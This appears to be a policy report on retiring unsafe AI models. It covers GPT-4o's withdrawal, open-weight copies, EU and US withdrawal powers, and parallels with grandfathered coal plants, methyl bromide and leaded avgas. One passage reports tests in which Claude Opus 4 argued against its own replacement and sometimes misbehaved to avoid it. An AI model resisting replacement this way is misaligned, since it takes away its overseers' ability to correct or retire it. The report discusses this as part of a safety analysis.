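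Users' consent is a limited defence, because it does not cover the murdered mother or the stalking victim, if the allegations are true. It also counts for less when a sycophantic model may have shaped the user's opinion of the model. This second argument needs care, because it could be used to dismiss every satisfied user as a victim, when most were probably neither deluded nor in danger.

The lives saved matter too, but it is fairer to compare GPT-4o with the newer models. If GPT-5.2 would have responded to Estrella at least as well, retiring GPT-4o did not remove that protection. The clinicians' results suggest that GPT-5.2 might have done so, though they tested GPT-5 before GPT-5.2 came out. But a suicidal person may confide only in a chatbot he already trusts, and a test with prepared conversations would not show this.

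Because OpenAI helped create users' attachment to GPT-4o, it has a duty to help them through the loss. It could have warned them earlier, arranged support with clinicians and contacted the heaviest users directly, all without keeping the model on sale.

The complaint about notice is the hardest to answer. The movement says Altman promised "plenty of advance notice" after the August protests, but users got 15 days. If OpenAI thought the danger was urgent, it is hard to explain why it kept selling access for six months. Otherwise, it had little reason to give individuals so much less notice than businesses. OpenAI may have feared that a longer notice period would prolong users' distress, but it did not give this as a reason.

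Withdrawing GPT-4o was also risky. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist with an AI companion on the model, feared that the shutdown could lead to suicides. Nobody seems to have published figures on whether it did. OpenAI is in the best position to find out, because it moved users' old conversations to newer models and could see how those users were doing afterwards.

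## Who has the power to withdraw an old AI model?

A developer can withdraw an old AI model wherever it controls the computers that run it. It shares that power when a cloud company resells the model, and it has almost no power over weights that users have downloaded. Regulators in the European Union can also order a withdrawal, but American regulators can do so only in particular fields.

### Models on servers and isolated machines

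Users of a chat product have the least control over which version they get. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI moved all its business and education workspaces to its newest models automatically. Administrators could turn older ones back on for a limited time, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. The same help page lists GPT-4o both as retired from ChatGPT and as one of the older models still available.

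An API customer can choose only among the versions the provider still runs. Anthropic now lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 as retired, so requests for it return a "not found" error, even if the code names the exact dated version. As Kim points out, a developer can keep an old version of an ordinary software library but not of a hosted model.

A cloud reseller sets its own end date, which is why Sonnet 4.5 is still available on Amazon Bedrock. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, most models launched there since 7 September 2026 come with six months' notice, and the rest with 45 days. GPT-6.1 Sol instead follows OpenAI's own terms, including an exception for safety or compliance, so OpenAI could probably shorten the notice for that model even on Amazon's cloud. A developer without such a clause might have to negotiate for shorter notice.

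Some customers run a model on machines that the developer cannot access. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had installed GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies in a cloud cut off from the internet. OpenAI could not disable that copy remotely, so withdrawing it would depend on the contract and on whoever runs the machines. A developer could supply software that stops working unless someone renews its licence, but a hospital or an army might reasonably refuse to rely on it.

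### Copies that nobody can recall

The developer of an open-weight model can take the files off its website, but existing copies keep working and their owners can pass them on.

*Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how long open-weight models stay installed. Ollama is a free program for running these models, and many users leave it open to anyone on the internet. The researchers scanned for these open servers every day from February 2025 to February 2026 and found about 13,000 on an average day. Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024, and a model from Mistral were among the installed models on 360 of the 362 days with data.

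Llama 3 was also fairly common. The scans produced about 4.8 million observations, each of one server on one day, and 515,420 of them included the standard Llama 3 package:

515,420 / 4.8 million ≈ 11 percent

For Mistral's package, the share was 13 percent. These figures count installed models, which people may no longer use, and private servers may differ from exposed ones. Most models disappeared much faster, and half of the 26,087 model names in the study appeared on 18 days or fewer.

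Owners of these servers rarely update them. For five security flaws in Ollama, Xu and colleagues tracked servers running a version older than the fix. By the end of the study, at most 2.9 percent had upgraded at the same internet address, while 30 to 65 percent had disappeared. Some of those may have returned at a new address with newer software, so the true upgrade rate could be higher. The study measured updates to the Ollama program, not the models, but an owner who ignores a security fix is unlikely to replace a model when its developer recommends a safer one.

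Many users do leave old models without being forced to. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked 62 language models through more than 108,000 papers that cited them. The study defined a model's lifespan as the time its use in research stayed above half its peak. Lifespans fell by 23 percent with each later year of release, and it made little difference whether the weights were open. Over four years this compounds to

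0.77⁴ ≈ 0.35

so a model from 2023 would stay popular with researchers for about a third as long as one from 2019. This is less reassuring about misuse, because someone who values an old model for its weak safeguards has a reason to keep it.

Hosting companies have some influence over open-weight models. Ten of them, led by Alibaba Cloud, accounted for 47 percent of the observations in the Ollama study. Xu and colleagues suggest that these companies warn customers about exposed servers and change unsafe default settings. A host could also ban a dangerous model, but it would have to inspect its customers' machines to enforce the ban, and users could move the files to their own computers.

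### Measures short of shutdown

A developer that still controls a model can make it less dangerous without removing it. According to *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), the developer can limit who uses the model, how often, with which capabilities and for what purposes, or shut it down completely. It can also combine these measures. O'Brien and colleagues restricted their advice to models that the developer or another supplier controls, because they considered the measures largely unenforceable for open models.

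Closing a model to new customers stops the number of dependent users from growing. AWS does this on Bedrock as soon as a model's notice period begins. Existing customers who are actively using the model keep access, but those who go 15 days without using it may lose access. The measure does nothing about harm that current users cause or suffer.

Rate limits reduce harms that depend on volume, such as mass-produced fraud, but they hardly help if a single answer is dangerous. In one hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, and people then use the model to run agents that destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the lower limit but exempts customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services.

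Filters can block recognisable outputs, such as malicious code or the genetic sequence of a virus. They are less suited to sycophancy, because each reply may look harmless while the damage builds up over weeks. Routing can work better for sycophancy, since the system only has to detect that a conversation has become sensitive and pass it to a safer model. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o before withdrawing it.

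Access for named users is the most useful measure for people who cannot migrate. The developer withdraws the model from the public but keeps it running for customers who have shown that they need it. This prevents everyone else from using the model by accident or out of habit, but it may not stop a determined attacker. In another of the 2023 scenarios, a company considers preserving access for approved customers but shuts the model down completely because attackers could break into those customers' accounts. Named access is a poor choice if an attacker could cause a catastrophe with one stolen account.

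Since 2023 some of these measures have become common business practice. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeated the list and stressed that developers need monitoring and agreed thresholds before they can use the measures. EU law now lists restriction alongside withdrawal and recall. But AWS applies its limits to every model it retires, safe or not, and there is less public evidence that developers have prepared restrictions for a model that turns out to be dangerous.

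A model becomes harder to withdraw as more people depend on it, so preparation matters. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft removed its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta removed its science model Galactica after three days, before either had many dependent users. GPT-4o was 21 months old when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers write the right to restrict a model into their contracts and agree on substitutes with safety-critical customers in advance.

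### Keeping the weights without running the model

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It still retires models because, according to its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the cost and complexity of running them grow roughly in proportion to their number.

Storing a model is much cheaper than offering it. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. To answer even one user, the provider must load all of it into the memory of specialised chips, which takes at least 11 chips if each holds 192 gigabytes. A public service also needs spare capacity, staff and monitoring.

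Preserving a retired model lets the developer bring it back if the retirement was a mistake, and lets researchers study a dangerous version in private. Anthropic also hopes preservation will reduce the risk of models misbehaving to avoid replacement. In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 preferred to argue against its own replacement by ethical means, but sometimes misbehaved when it had no ethical options. The company gives the possible welfare of its models as a further, more speculative reason.

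None of this helps a customer whose software has stopped working. Stored weights can also be stolen. The most drastic option O'Brien and colleagues describe is destroying a model, but Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of its released models has no stated exception for one that proves dangerous.

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to all paying chat users, and to API customers who request access, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company plans to approve requests liberally but has not promised the same access to other retired models. This arrangement shows that access by request is practical, but Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because it considered the model unusually well behaved. Approving users for an unsafe model would require much stricter checks.

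### What European authorities can order

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives authorities explicit powers over AI products already in use. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the first formal amendments to the Act, which took effect on 27 July 2026. Under the amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), withdrawal stops a system from being supplied. Recall also covers systems that customers already have, and means returning them, taking them out of service or disabling them.

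Article 111 gives older products more time or exempts them. "High-risk" systems are those used in sensitive fields such as hiring and education, or built into regulated products such as medical devices.

| Product | On the market before | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Compliance by 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems in sensitive fields | 2 December 2027 | Nothing, unless the design changes significantly |
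| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Nothing, unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems for public authorities | The date for their type above | Compliance by 2 August 2030 |
| Parts of the EU's own large databases | 2 August 2027 | Compliance by the end of 2030 |
| Generators of synthetic text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Marked outputs by 2 December 2026 |

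The exemption does not cover practices that the Act bans outright, such as harmful manipulation.

To qualify for the exemption, a high-risk system originally had to be on the market by 2 August 2026. The 2026 Digital Omnibus amendments postponed that date by 16 months for sensitive fields and two years for regulated products. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they also clarified that one lawfully marketed unit qualifies other units of the same type and model. A manufacturer could therefore keep selling an exempt design after the deadline, which affects its incentive to replace that design.

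National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems. If an authority finds that a risky system breaks the Act, it must require the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days, or about three weeks. A recall could therefore cut short both Anthropic's 60-day notice period and OpenAI's six-month one. If the company does not comply, the authority can impose its own measures. It can also give orders to distributors and business users.

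The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office, part of the European Commission, sole responsibility for most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, which would include ChatGPT. The Office can order a recall and fine a company for each day it fails to comply. National authorities remain responsible for the exceptions, including many systems used in policing and finance, as AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* explains.

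These powers have gaps. An order normally requires a breach of the Act. A separate power covers dangerous systems that comply with the Act, but only if they are high-risk. A sycophantic chatbot might be neither high-risk nor in breach, unless a regulator could show that it broke the ban on harmful manipulation. Article 111 also appears to exempt operators of some high-risk systems from everything in the Act except the banned practices, so an authority might have to use other product-safety laws.

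The Commission has a separate power under Article 93 to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses the request can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission asked Meta to withdraw Llama 3, Meta could stop distributing it but could not delete the copies on other people's servers. The Act also exempts people who run a model for purely personal use, and systems used only for defence or national security, where isolated copies are especially likely.

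### What American law allows

No US federal law gives an agency general power to withdraw an AI model, but some agencies can act within their own fields. The Food and Drug Administration can order the recall of a medical device, including software, that is reasonably likely to cause serious injury or death. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has made companies delete models built on improperly obtained data, as in its 2021 settlement with the photo app Everalbum. A court could also order a company to stop offering a model, perhaps in one of the suits states have brought against OpenAI, but this would probably take years.

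California's 2025 law on the most advanced models requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not let the state order a model off the market.

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model is released. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties.

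Requiring approval before release would not affect a model that people already use. For old models, it matters much more whether the power to block covers models already on sale. Liability could also help, because a developer would have to pay for some of the damage caused by a dangerous agent it left online.

### One supplier, one switch or none

No single public authority or airport can quickly end the use of leaded avgas, because thousands of airports sell it and most are not allowed to stop on their own. The sole supplier of TEL, the fuel's lead additive, could end its use for everyone by stopping production, but that would cut off air ambulances as well as recreational pilots.

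The developer of a hosted model can act alone to withdraw it, and can let a few existing accounts keep using the old version. An airport with one tank has to sell everyone the same fuel. A developer therefore has less reason than an airport to keep a harmful product available to everyone for the sake of a minority.

For an open-weight model, the important decision is whether to release the weights. If production of tetraethyl lead (TEL) stopped, the remaining leaded fuel would soon run out. But a downloaded model doesn't run out with use, and anyone who has a copy can make more.

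## Does exempting old systems keep them in use longer?

Exempting old systems usually keeps them in use longer. If a rule makes new equipment more expensive but exempts old equipment, owners put off replacing what they have. In the best-studied case, a US pollution rule from 1977 exempted existing coal boilers, which made a boiler 60 percent less likely to be retired in a given year. An exemption can still be justified. The phase-out of the fumigant methyl bromide suggests that an exemption can shrink to nothing if users have to keep proving that they need it.

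### Why owners hold on

Economists call these rules vintage-differentiated regulation, because their strictness depends on when a product entered service. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) explains their effect with a simple model in which a machine earns the same amount every year but costs more to maintain as it ages. The owner scraps the machine when annual maintenance costs more than it earns in a year.

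Suppose a new machine costs M dollars, and its yearly maintenance starts at nothing and rises by c dollars each year. If it lasts T years, it must earn cT a year, because that is what maintenance costs when the owner gives up. Ignoring interest, it then earns cT²/2 more than its maintenance over its whole life. Competition keeps this surplus just large enough to cover the purchase price, so

T = √(2M / c)

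A machine that costs $50,000, and whose maintenance costs rise by $1,000 a year, stays in use for 10 years. If a new rule requires pollution controls that add $10,500 to the price, it stays in use for 11 years.

Exempt machines also stay in use longer, even though their owners don't pay for controls. Fewer people buy new machines, so the goods the machines produce become scarcer and more expensive. In the example, each machine's earnings rise from $10,000 to $11,000 a year, so an old machine that would have been scrapped after 10 years is worth running for another year.

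Total pollution can therefore rise at first. The rule makes each new machine cleaner but leaves more old ones running. If new machines were already much cleaner before the rule, delaying the replacement of old ones can add more pollution than the controls prevent. Pollution falls once the old machines wear out, which Stavins expects to take longest for things that last for decades, such as power plants and buildings.

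### Cars

Owners scrap a car when the next repair would cost more than the difference between the repaired car's value and its scrap value. When new cars become more expensive, used car prices rise too, so more repairs become worthwhile.

In 1982 the economist Howard Gruenspecht estimated this effect for the American emission standards on 1981 cars. According to Stavins, he found that the standards reduced new-car sales by 2 to 5 percent over five years. Carbon monoxide emissions were about 1 percent higher than they would have been without the standards for the first four years, and hydrocarbons were up to 2 percent higher. Nitrogen oxides fell from the start. By 1990, carbon monoxide would be 4.5 percent lower and hydrocarbons 15 percent lower. Most of these figures were forecasts, because Gruenspecht published them only a year after the standards took effect. He also calculated that paying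 owners $250 to scrap 15-year-old cars would give cleaner air than either the existing standards or no standards.

Later evidence suggests the effect on cars is moderate. Jacobsen and van Benthem (2015), in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, estimated that when used cars gain 1 percent in value, owners scrap 0.7 percent fewer of them. In their model of fuel economy standards, 13 to 16 percent of the expected fuel savings are lost because old cars stay on the road.

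### Coal plants

The effect was much larger for coal plants. Congress added the New Source Review programme to the Clean Air Act in 1977. The programme effectively required large new coal boilers to have scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the exhaust. Installing one on a 100-megawatt boiler cost $25 million to $150 million. Existing boilers were exempt unless their owners substantially modified them.

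Congress expected the old boilers to retire after about 30 years, but more than 40 percent of those running in 1977 were still running in 2018, according to the working paper *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022). In the journal version, Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues (2025) estimated that the exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 percent. This implies an annual retirement rate of about 4 percent without the exemption and 1.6 percent with it. If those rates stayed constant, the average boiler would run for another 25 years without the exemption and for more than 60 with it.

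Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year. In the final version of the paper, the estimated damage from the extra sulphur dioxide is up to $2.5 billion a year. The working paper's estimate was far higher, so the size of the damage is much less certain than the delay in retiring the boilers.

It is also less certain that keeping old plants always means more pollution. Stavins describes a 1993 study which found that regulation raised the average age of power plants by more than 22 percent, but that age mostly had no significant effect on emissions. This may be because new plants had stopped becoming more fuel-efficient in the 1970s. By 2012 the difference between old and new plants was clearer. Legal Planet's *Out with the old in with the new* (2012) quotes official figures showing that about 26 percent of older coal units had sulphur dioxide controls, compared with 63 percent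 of newer ones.

Owners of old coal plants could lose a plant's exemption by improving it too much, which gave them a reason not to invest in it. The study *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* found some evidence that this risk reduced investment in old plants, but no discernible effect on how they operated. Under the EU's AI Act, an older high-risk system similarly loses its exemption if its design changes significantly.

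Congress set no end date for the coal exemption, so it continued by default. Varadarajan (2003) describes two Senate bills from 1998 that would have ended it, one of them after a ten-year delay. Neither passed, although old sources emitted about two-thirds of the country's sulphur dioxide.

### The case for exemptions

The usual argument for exempting existing equipment is fairness. Hsu (2006) summarises the reasoning behind the 1977 exemption as being that owners had invested under the old rules, and that a government that changes the rules midway discourages future investment. Building pollution controls into a new plant is also usually cheaper than adding them to an old one.

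These are good reasons to give owners time, but they weaken as the equipment ages. The owner of a boiler built to last 30 years has little claim to special treatment in its fortieth year. Nash and Revesz conclude in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* (2007) that exemptions without significant limits create bad incentives and that fairness does not justify them.

An exemption can also make it possible to pass a rule, because existing owners can organise against the rule and future buyers cannot. California motorists, for example, defeated a requirement to retrofit their cars in the 1960s. But established companies may also like strict rules for new plants because they keep competitors out, so their demand for an exemption is weak evidence of hardship.

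The strongest reason for an exemption is that a sudden ban could cut off something people need for their safety. Airliners, for example, use halon 1301, a gas that damages the ozone layer, to put out fires in engines and cargo holds. Countries in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, have stopped producing halon for this purpose, but aircraft can still use recovered stocks. These will run out in about 2035, give or take four years, according to the *Progress Report* (2026) of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), which advises those countries. Airlines have had decades to replace halon without losing their fire protection, but they still depend on it.

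### Exemptions that expire

The Montreal Protocol allows exemptions after a chemical's phase-out date, but for most uses a country has to apply. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25* sets out the general test. The use must be necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and there must be no available alternative that is technically and economically feasible and acceptable for health and the environment. Even then, countries may produce more of the chemical only if users have taken all economically feasible steps to reduce their use and emissions, and existing stocks are insufficient.

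The test for exempting methyl bromide is looser. Farmers used this toxic gas to kill pests in soil, and others used it in flour mills and food stores. Developed countries had to stop by 2005 and developing countries by 2015, except for "critical" uses. A use is critical if losing the chemical would cause "significant market disruption" and no feasible alternative exists. The country must also show that it is making an appropriate effort to develop and approve alternatives.

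A country applied separately for each use, such as growing strawberry plants, and stated how many tonnes it needed. A committee of TEAP checked the technical case and could recommend a smaller amount. The treaty's members then decided at a meeting, usually for one year at a time. If a country did not apply again, its exemption ended.

The table shows total exemptions for each year, calculated from TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) and, for 2025, from the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026). Totals above 1,000 tonnes are rounded to the nearest hundred.

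| Year | Tonnes | Year | Tonnes | Year | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,100 | 2012 | 1,300 | 2019 | 117 |
| 2006 | 13,400 | 2013 | 611 | 2020 | 89 |
| 2007 | 9,200 | 2014 | 484 | 2021 | 70 |
| 2008 | 7,000 | 2015 | 745 | 2022 | 44 |
| 2009 | 5,300 | 2016 | 658 | 2023 | 53 |
| 2010 | 3,900 | 2017 | 290 | 2024 | 4 |
| 2011 | 2,300 | 2018 | 245 | 2025 | 3 |

The total rose in 2015 because the developing countries' deadline arrived and some of them applied for the first time. Nobody applied in 2026.

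Countries failed to agree on the first methyl bromide exemptions in 2003 and had to hold a special meeting the following March. They eventually approved 86 percent of what developed countries had requested for 2005. The United States received about 9,550 tonnes, or 60 percent of the total. The requirement to use existing stocks first did little that year. American companies had held almost 13,000 tonnes in stock in 2004, but the US still acquired 7,613 tonnes of newly produced or imported methyl bromide for its critical uses in 2005. Some of the stock may have been for other purposes, and its private owners did not have to release it.

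Each country applying also decided for itself whether losing methyl bromide would disrupt a market, and TEAP was not responsible for checking this. The yearly review therefore allowed a fast phase-out but could not force one. Under the same rules, the European Union went from 4,393 tonnes in 2005 to none in 2009, while the United States continued until 2016.

Some small exemptions hardly shrank for years. Canada received an exemption for about 5 tonnes of methyl bromide a year from 2011 to 2022 for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island. The main substitute, chloropicrin, was used elsewhere in Canada, but the island's government refused to allow it on its own because it might contaminate groundwater. Yet the methyl bromide mixture that the nursery used was already one-third chloropicrin, and yearly tests since 2015 had found neither chemical in the groundwater. The exemption ended only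 after Canada planned a series of cuts and the nursery switched to growing plants indoors without soil.

The official totals may also make the phase-out look more complete than it was. TEAP thinks unreported stocks may have totaled about 1,000 tonnes in 2024, and recent surveys have found methyl bromide in sectors not permitted to use it.

### The exemption with no end date

The treaty does not limit the use of methyl bromide for quarantine and pre-shipment treatment, which kills pests in traded goods, so nobody has to apply or show that alternatives have failed. In 2024, 39 countries used about 8,000 tonnes this way, more than the total for critical uses in any year since 2007.

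This comparison is useful because it involves two uses of the same chemical. TEAP expects many countries to need methyl bromide against particular quarantine pests for a long time, but it says several alternatives for pre-shipment treatment work at least as well and are safer. A yearly review would probably have ended some pre-shipment use by now.

The American exemption for leaded avgas is closer to the quarantine exemption than to the critical-use one. The ban on leaded petrol applied only to road vehicles and set no end date or lead limit for aviation. Buyers also do not have to show that they need leaded fuel.

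Avgas also differs from the coal case because new aircraft are allowed to use leaded fuel too. The exemption therefore does not make new aircraft more expensive than old ones, and it cannot explain why the fleet is so old. It does harm by weakening the incentive to replace the fuel and by letting manufacturers add more aircraft that need 100-octane fuel.

If the EPA applied its future lead limits only to new engines, old aircraft could still stay in use longer, as exempted coal plants did. Any increase in the price of new aircraft would give owners another reason to keep their old ones, and the fleet already changes slowly. The limits would work much better if they covered the fuel that existing aircraft burn.

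Section 770, the rule that protects sales of leaded avgas (100LL), expires at the end of 2030, but if nobody acts, the fuel will stay legal in most of the country. A methyl bromide exemption, by contrast, ended if nobody acted.

The FAA could reverse this by banning 100LL from a fixed date, except for engine models with no workable substitute. It could review the list every year and limit the number of gallons. Applications by model would be manageable, just as countries applied for a crop rather than for each farm. If aircraft that need 100 octane burn 70 percent of the fuel, the first exemption could be as large as

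0.70 × 180 million = 126 million gallons a year

It would shrink as the FAA approved unleaded fuels for more engines and airports began to sell them.

The Canadian case suggests that the FAA would have to judge for itself whether a substitute was workable, and ask any manufacturer that disagreed for evidence. Whoever can block a substitute can also prolong the exemption, and engine makers have some power to block unleaded avgas.

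Many airports have only one fuel tank, so the FAA might have to choose some airports in each region to keep selling 100LL. Owners who still needed it would have to fly farther for fuel, which would give them a reason to switch as soon as they could.

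## How much should users who cannot migrate delay the retirement of an unsafe model?

The needs of users who cannot migrate rarely justify keeping an unsafe model available to everyone. They can justify a short extension for those users alone if their use causes little of the harm and a few more months would make the cut-off much less damaging. The same reasoning can give a different answer for leaded aviation fuel, because the aircraft that depend on it probably emit most of the lead.

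### Where the two cases differ

| | Leaded avgas | An old AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Life of the equipment | Nearly 50 years so far for the average single-engine airplane | Often 6 to 12 months |
| Time to find a substitute | More than 30 years so far | Usually none, though some customers need months to adapt |
| Who bears the harm | Mostly neighbours, especially young children | Users, strangers or both, depending on the fault |
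| Dependent users' share of the harm | Probably about 70 percent | Unknown, but the provider could estimate it |
| How the hazard changes | Each gallon releases about the same amount of lead | Misuse methods spread and attachment can grow |

A six-month delay is about 1 percent of the life of a 50-year-old airplane, but more than a quarter of the 641 days that GPT-4o spent in ChatGPT, by Wu's count. Models now last 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24, according to trackers that Kim cites, so the same delay could extend a model's life by half or double it. Someone who bought an airplane in 1978 had little reason to expect its fuel to disappear, but a company that builds on a model in 2026 can see that models do not last and should plan for its retirement.

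Aviation has also missed its target dates before. FAA's *Aviation Gasoline* (2012) set a goal of having an unleaded fuel for most of the fleet by 2018. The target is now 2030, and that may slip too. An AI developer, by contrast, usually has a successor on sale before it retires a model. The customers who need longer mostly have to retest, retrain or get a new approval, and they can estimate how long that will take, so an extension for them is more likely to end on time.

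Dependent users' share of the harm matters most when the extension is narrow. For most faults in an AI model, that share is probably much smaller than in aviation. Sycophancy may be an exception, because the people most attached to a model may also be the ones it harms most.

Another difference from leaded fuel is that people who misuse a model look for ways around each new filter and share what they find. A long extension is therefore riskier than one would estimate from the harm in its first month.

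### What earlier comparisons add

Several writers have compared AI with leaded petrol, though none was discussing when to retire a model. Wentworth (2022) argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that testing could not have revealed the harm from lead, because a test would have had to run for decades on a large scale. An old AI model may likewise be doing slow damage that nobody has measured, but its successor has had even less time to reveal such damage, so a developer who replaces the old model could remove a known fault and introduce an unknown one.

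Wentworth probably overstates how hidden the danger was. Changing Lanes' *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (2024) reports that Alice Hamilton, an expert on industrial poisons at Harvard, warned in 1925 that leaded petrol threatened public health. General Motors, which had money at stake, dismissed the warning. A developer that earns subscription revenue from an unsafe model has a similar reason to underrate the evidence, and so do users who would lose access.

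Changing Lanes also blames General Motors for passing over ethanol, a safer additive that the company could not patent. That criticism does not apply to today's aircraft, because ethanol corrodes their parts. Whether an AI model has a safe substitute likewise depends on the particular use.

The comparison is most overstated in *AI and Gasoline*, a post by Weinstein (2026) that likens all generative AI to tetraethyl lead and says "nobody really needs" its applications. If nobody needed them, retiring a model would be easy. Most of the harms Weinstein lists, such as data centres' use of power and water, would also continue if users moved to a newer version.

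### How severe is the harm, and who bears it?

The developer first has to estimate how much harm each extra month of keeping the unsafe model available would do, compared with moving users to its successor. It then has to estimate how much of that harm would come from the users who cannot leave. That share depends heavily on what is wrong with the model.

Suppose a hospital uses an old model to summarise patient records. The hospital's need for the model is the same whatever the fault, but the safety of an extension depends on the fault. If criminals can easily get the model to write fraudulent messages, an extension for the hospital is fairly safe, because its use causes almost none of the harm. But if the model invents drug doses, the hospital is one of the most dangerous places to keep it running.

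Developers should set the level of harm that triggers a shutdown before they face angry customers, because a threshold written in advance is harder to loosen when a popular model crosses it. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends reviewing such thresholds regularly.

### Is the successor safer?

Retiring a model reduces harm only if its users move to something safer. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) tested whether outsiders can check whether the replacement is safer. They took the latest safety report from each of nine developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and tried to link its results to the model version customers use through the API.

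They could not do so for any of the nine. Seven developers publish numerical safety results, and six compare the safety of successive versions. But only Anthropic names the exact version it tested, and some of its figures are the highest scores from several internal versions, not all of which had safeguards. No developer gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests is the one in the safety report.

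OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, covers "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". API customers use dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and OpenAI does not say in the report which dated version produced the results.

A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. A developer may replace the weights served under a general name, as DeepSeek did when it released ten documented versions as "deepseek-chat" in 19 months. It may also change the safety filters or the hidden instructions sent with each request. Independent testing could detect some of these changes, but six of the nine developers have terms that prohibit or could discourage it.

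Abraham and Bucknall used only public information, and one person did the scoring, though a co-author checked the evidence. Their results do not show that the developers' safety claims are false. A developer presumably knows which version it tested and can compare its own models. The gap matters more to a customer disputing a retirement, or a regulator deciding whether to order one, because both have to rely on what the developer tells them.

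The gap is also fixable. Replicate, a hosting company, labels each model version with a code calculated from its contents, so a tester can later confirm that nothing has changed.

A developer that retires a model for safety should therefore run the same tests on the old and new versions and publish the exact name of each version. It should test them as customers use them, with any content filters in place. For example, Microsoft's Azure cloud by default adds content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not have, so the same version may be safer from one supplier than from another.

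### Who cannot migrate, and who must prove it?

A customer knows the task, and the developer knows the models and can see who still uses them, so it makes sense for each to bear the burden of proof for what they know.

The customer should provide real examples of a task that the successor fails, explain what would happen if the service stopped, and propose a date for leaving. The developer should check whether a new prompt or setting would solve the problem and whether other customers with the same task have already moved. As with methyl bromide, the exemption should end unless the customer applies again and still qualifies.

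A strict procedure would favour large companies with staff to run the tests. A disabled person who relies on a model every day cannot be expected to produce a benchmark. Wu argues that a newer version may not replace the old one for the people who use it. For individuals, a supervised trial of the successor would be fairer. The developer should pay for the trial because it chose the deadline.

Some customers need one exact version because a regulator approved their product with it. These customers should first check that they still have that version. Abraham and Bucknall found that only five of nine developers document a way to lock a version so that it will not change without notice.

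### What would a cut-off break?

Kim's study showed that a cut-off can cause failures that nobody notices. Before a final shutdown, a developer could switch the model off for an hour at an announced time. This would reveal some hidden dependencies while they were still easy to fix.

Other damage remains after the software is fixed. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) uses its title as a term for the effects that outlast a withdrawn system. Staff may have lost the skill to do the work themselves, procedures may still assume the system exists, and its errors may remain in the records.

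The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. In 2021, the government had still compensated fewer than half of the recognised victims. Frimpong's other case, a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned, is much weaker evidence because nobody outside the company knows how it affected later hiring.

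These effects are a better argument for preparing for the retirement than for delaying it. Staff will not recover their skills while they keep relying on the model, and it may add more faulty records each month. Frimpong proposes a withdrawal checklist that includes preserving a record of the system's decisions, letting people contest them and naming someone responsible for repairs. A developer could grant an extension only if the customer does this work.

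### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose an unsafe model causes 100 units of harm a month, and users who cannot migrate account for 5 of them. Cutting those users off would cause 60 units of harm now but only 10 in six months, once they have had time to prepare. Everyone else can switch immediately without harm.

Six more months for everyone would do

6 × 100 = 600

units of harm in order to save 60 − 10 = 50. That is a very bad trade. Six more months for the dependent users alone would do

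6 × 5 = 30

units of harm and save the same 50, so the narrow extension is worthwhile.

Aircraft with high-octane engines probably cause about 70 percent of the lead emissions from aviation fuel. If dependent users likewise cause 70 of the 100 units of harm from an unsafe model, the narrow extension causes 6 × 70 = 420 units of harm, which also exceeds its benefit of 50. The narrow extension is worthwhile only if dependent users cause less than 50 / 600, or about 8 percent, of the harm.

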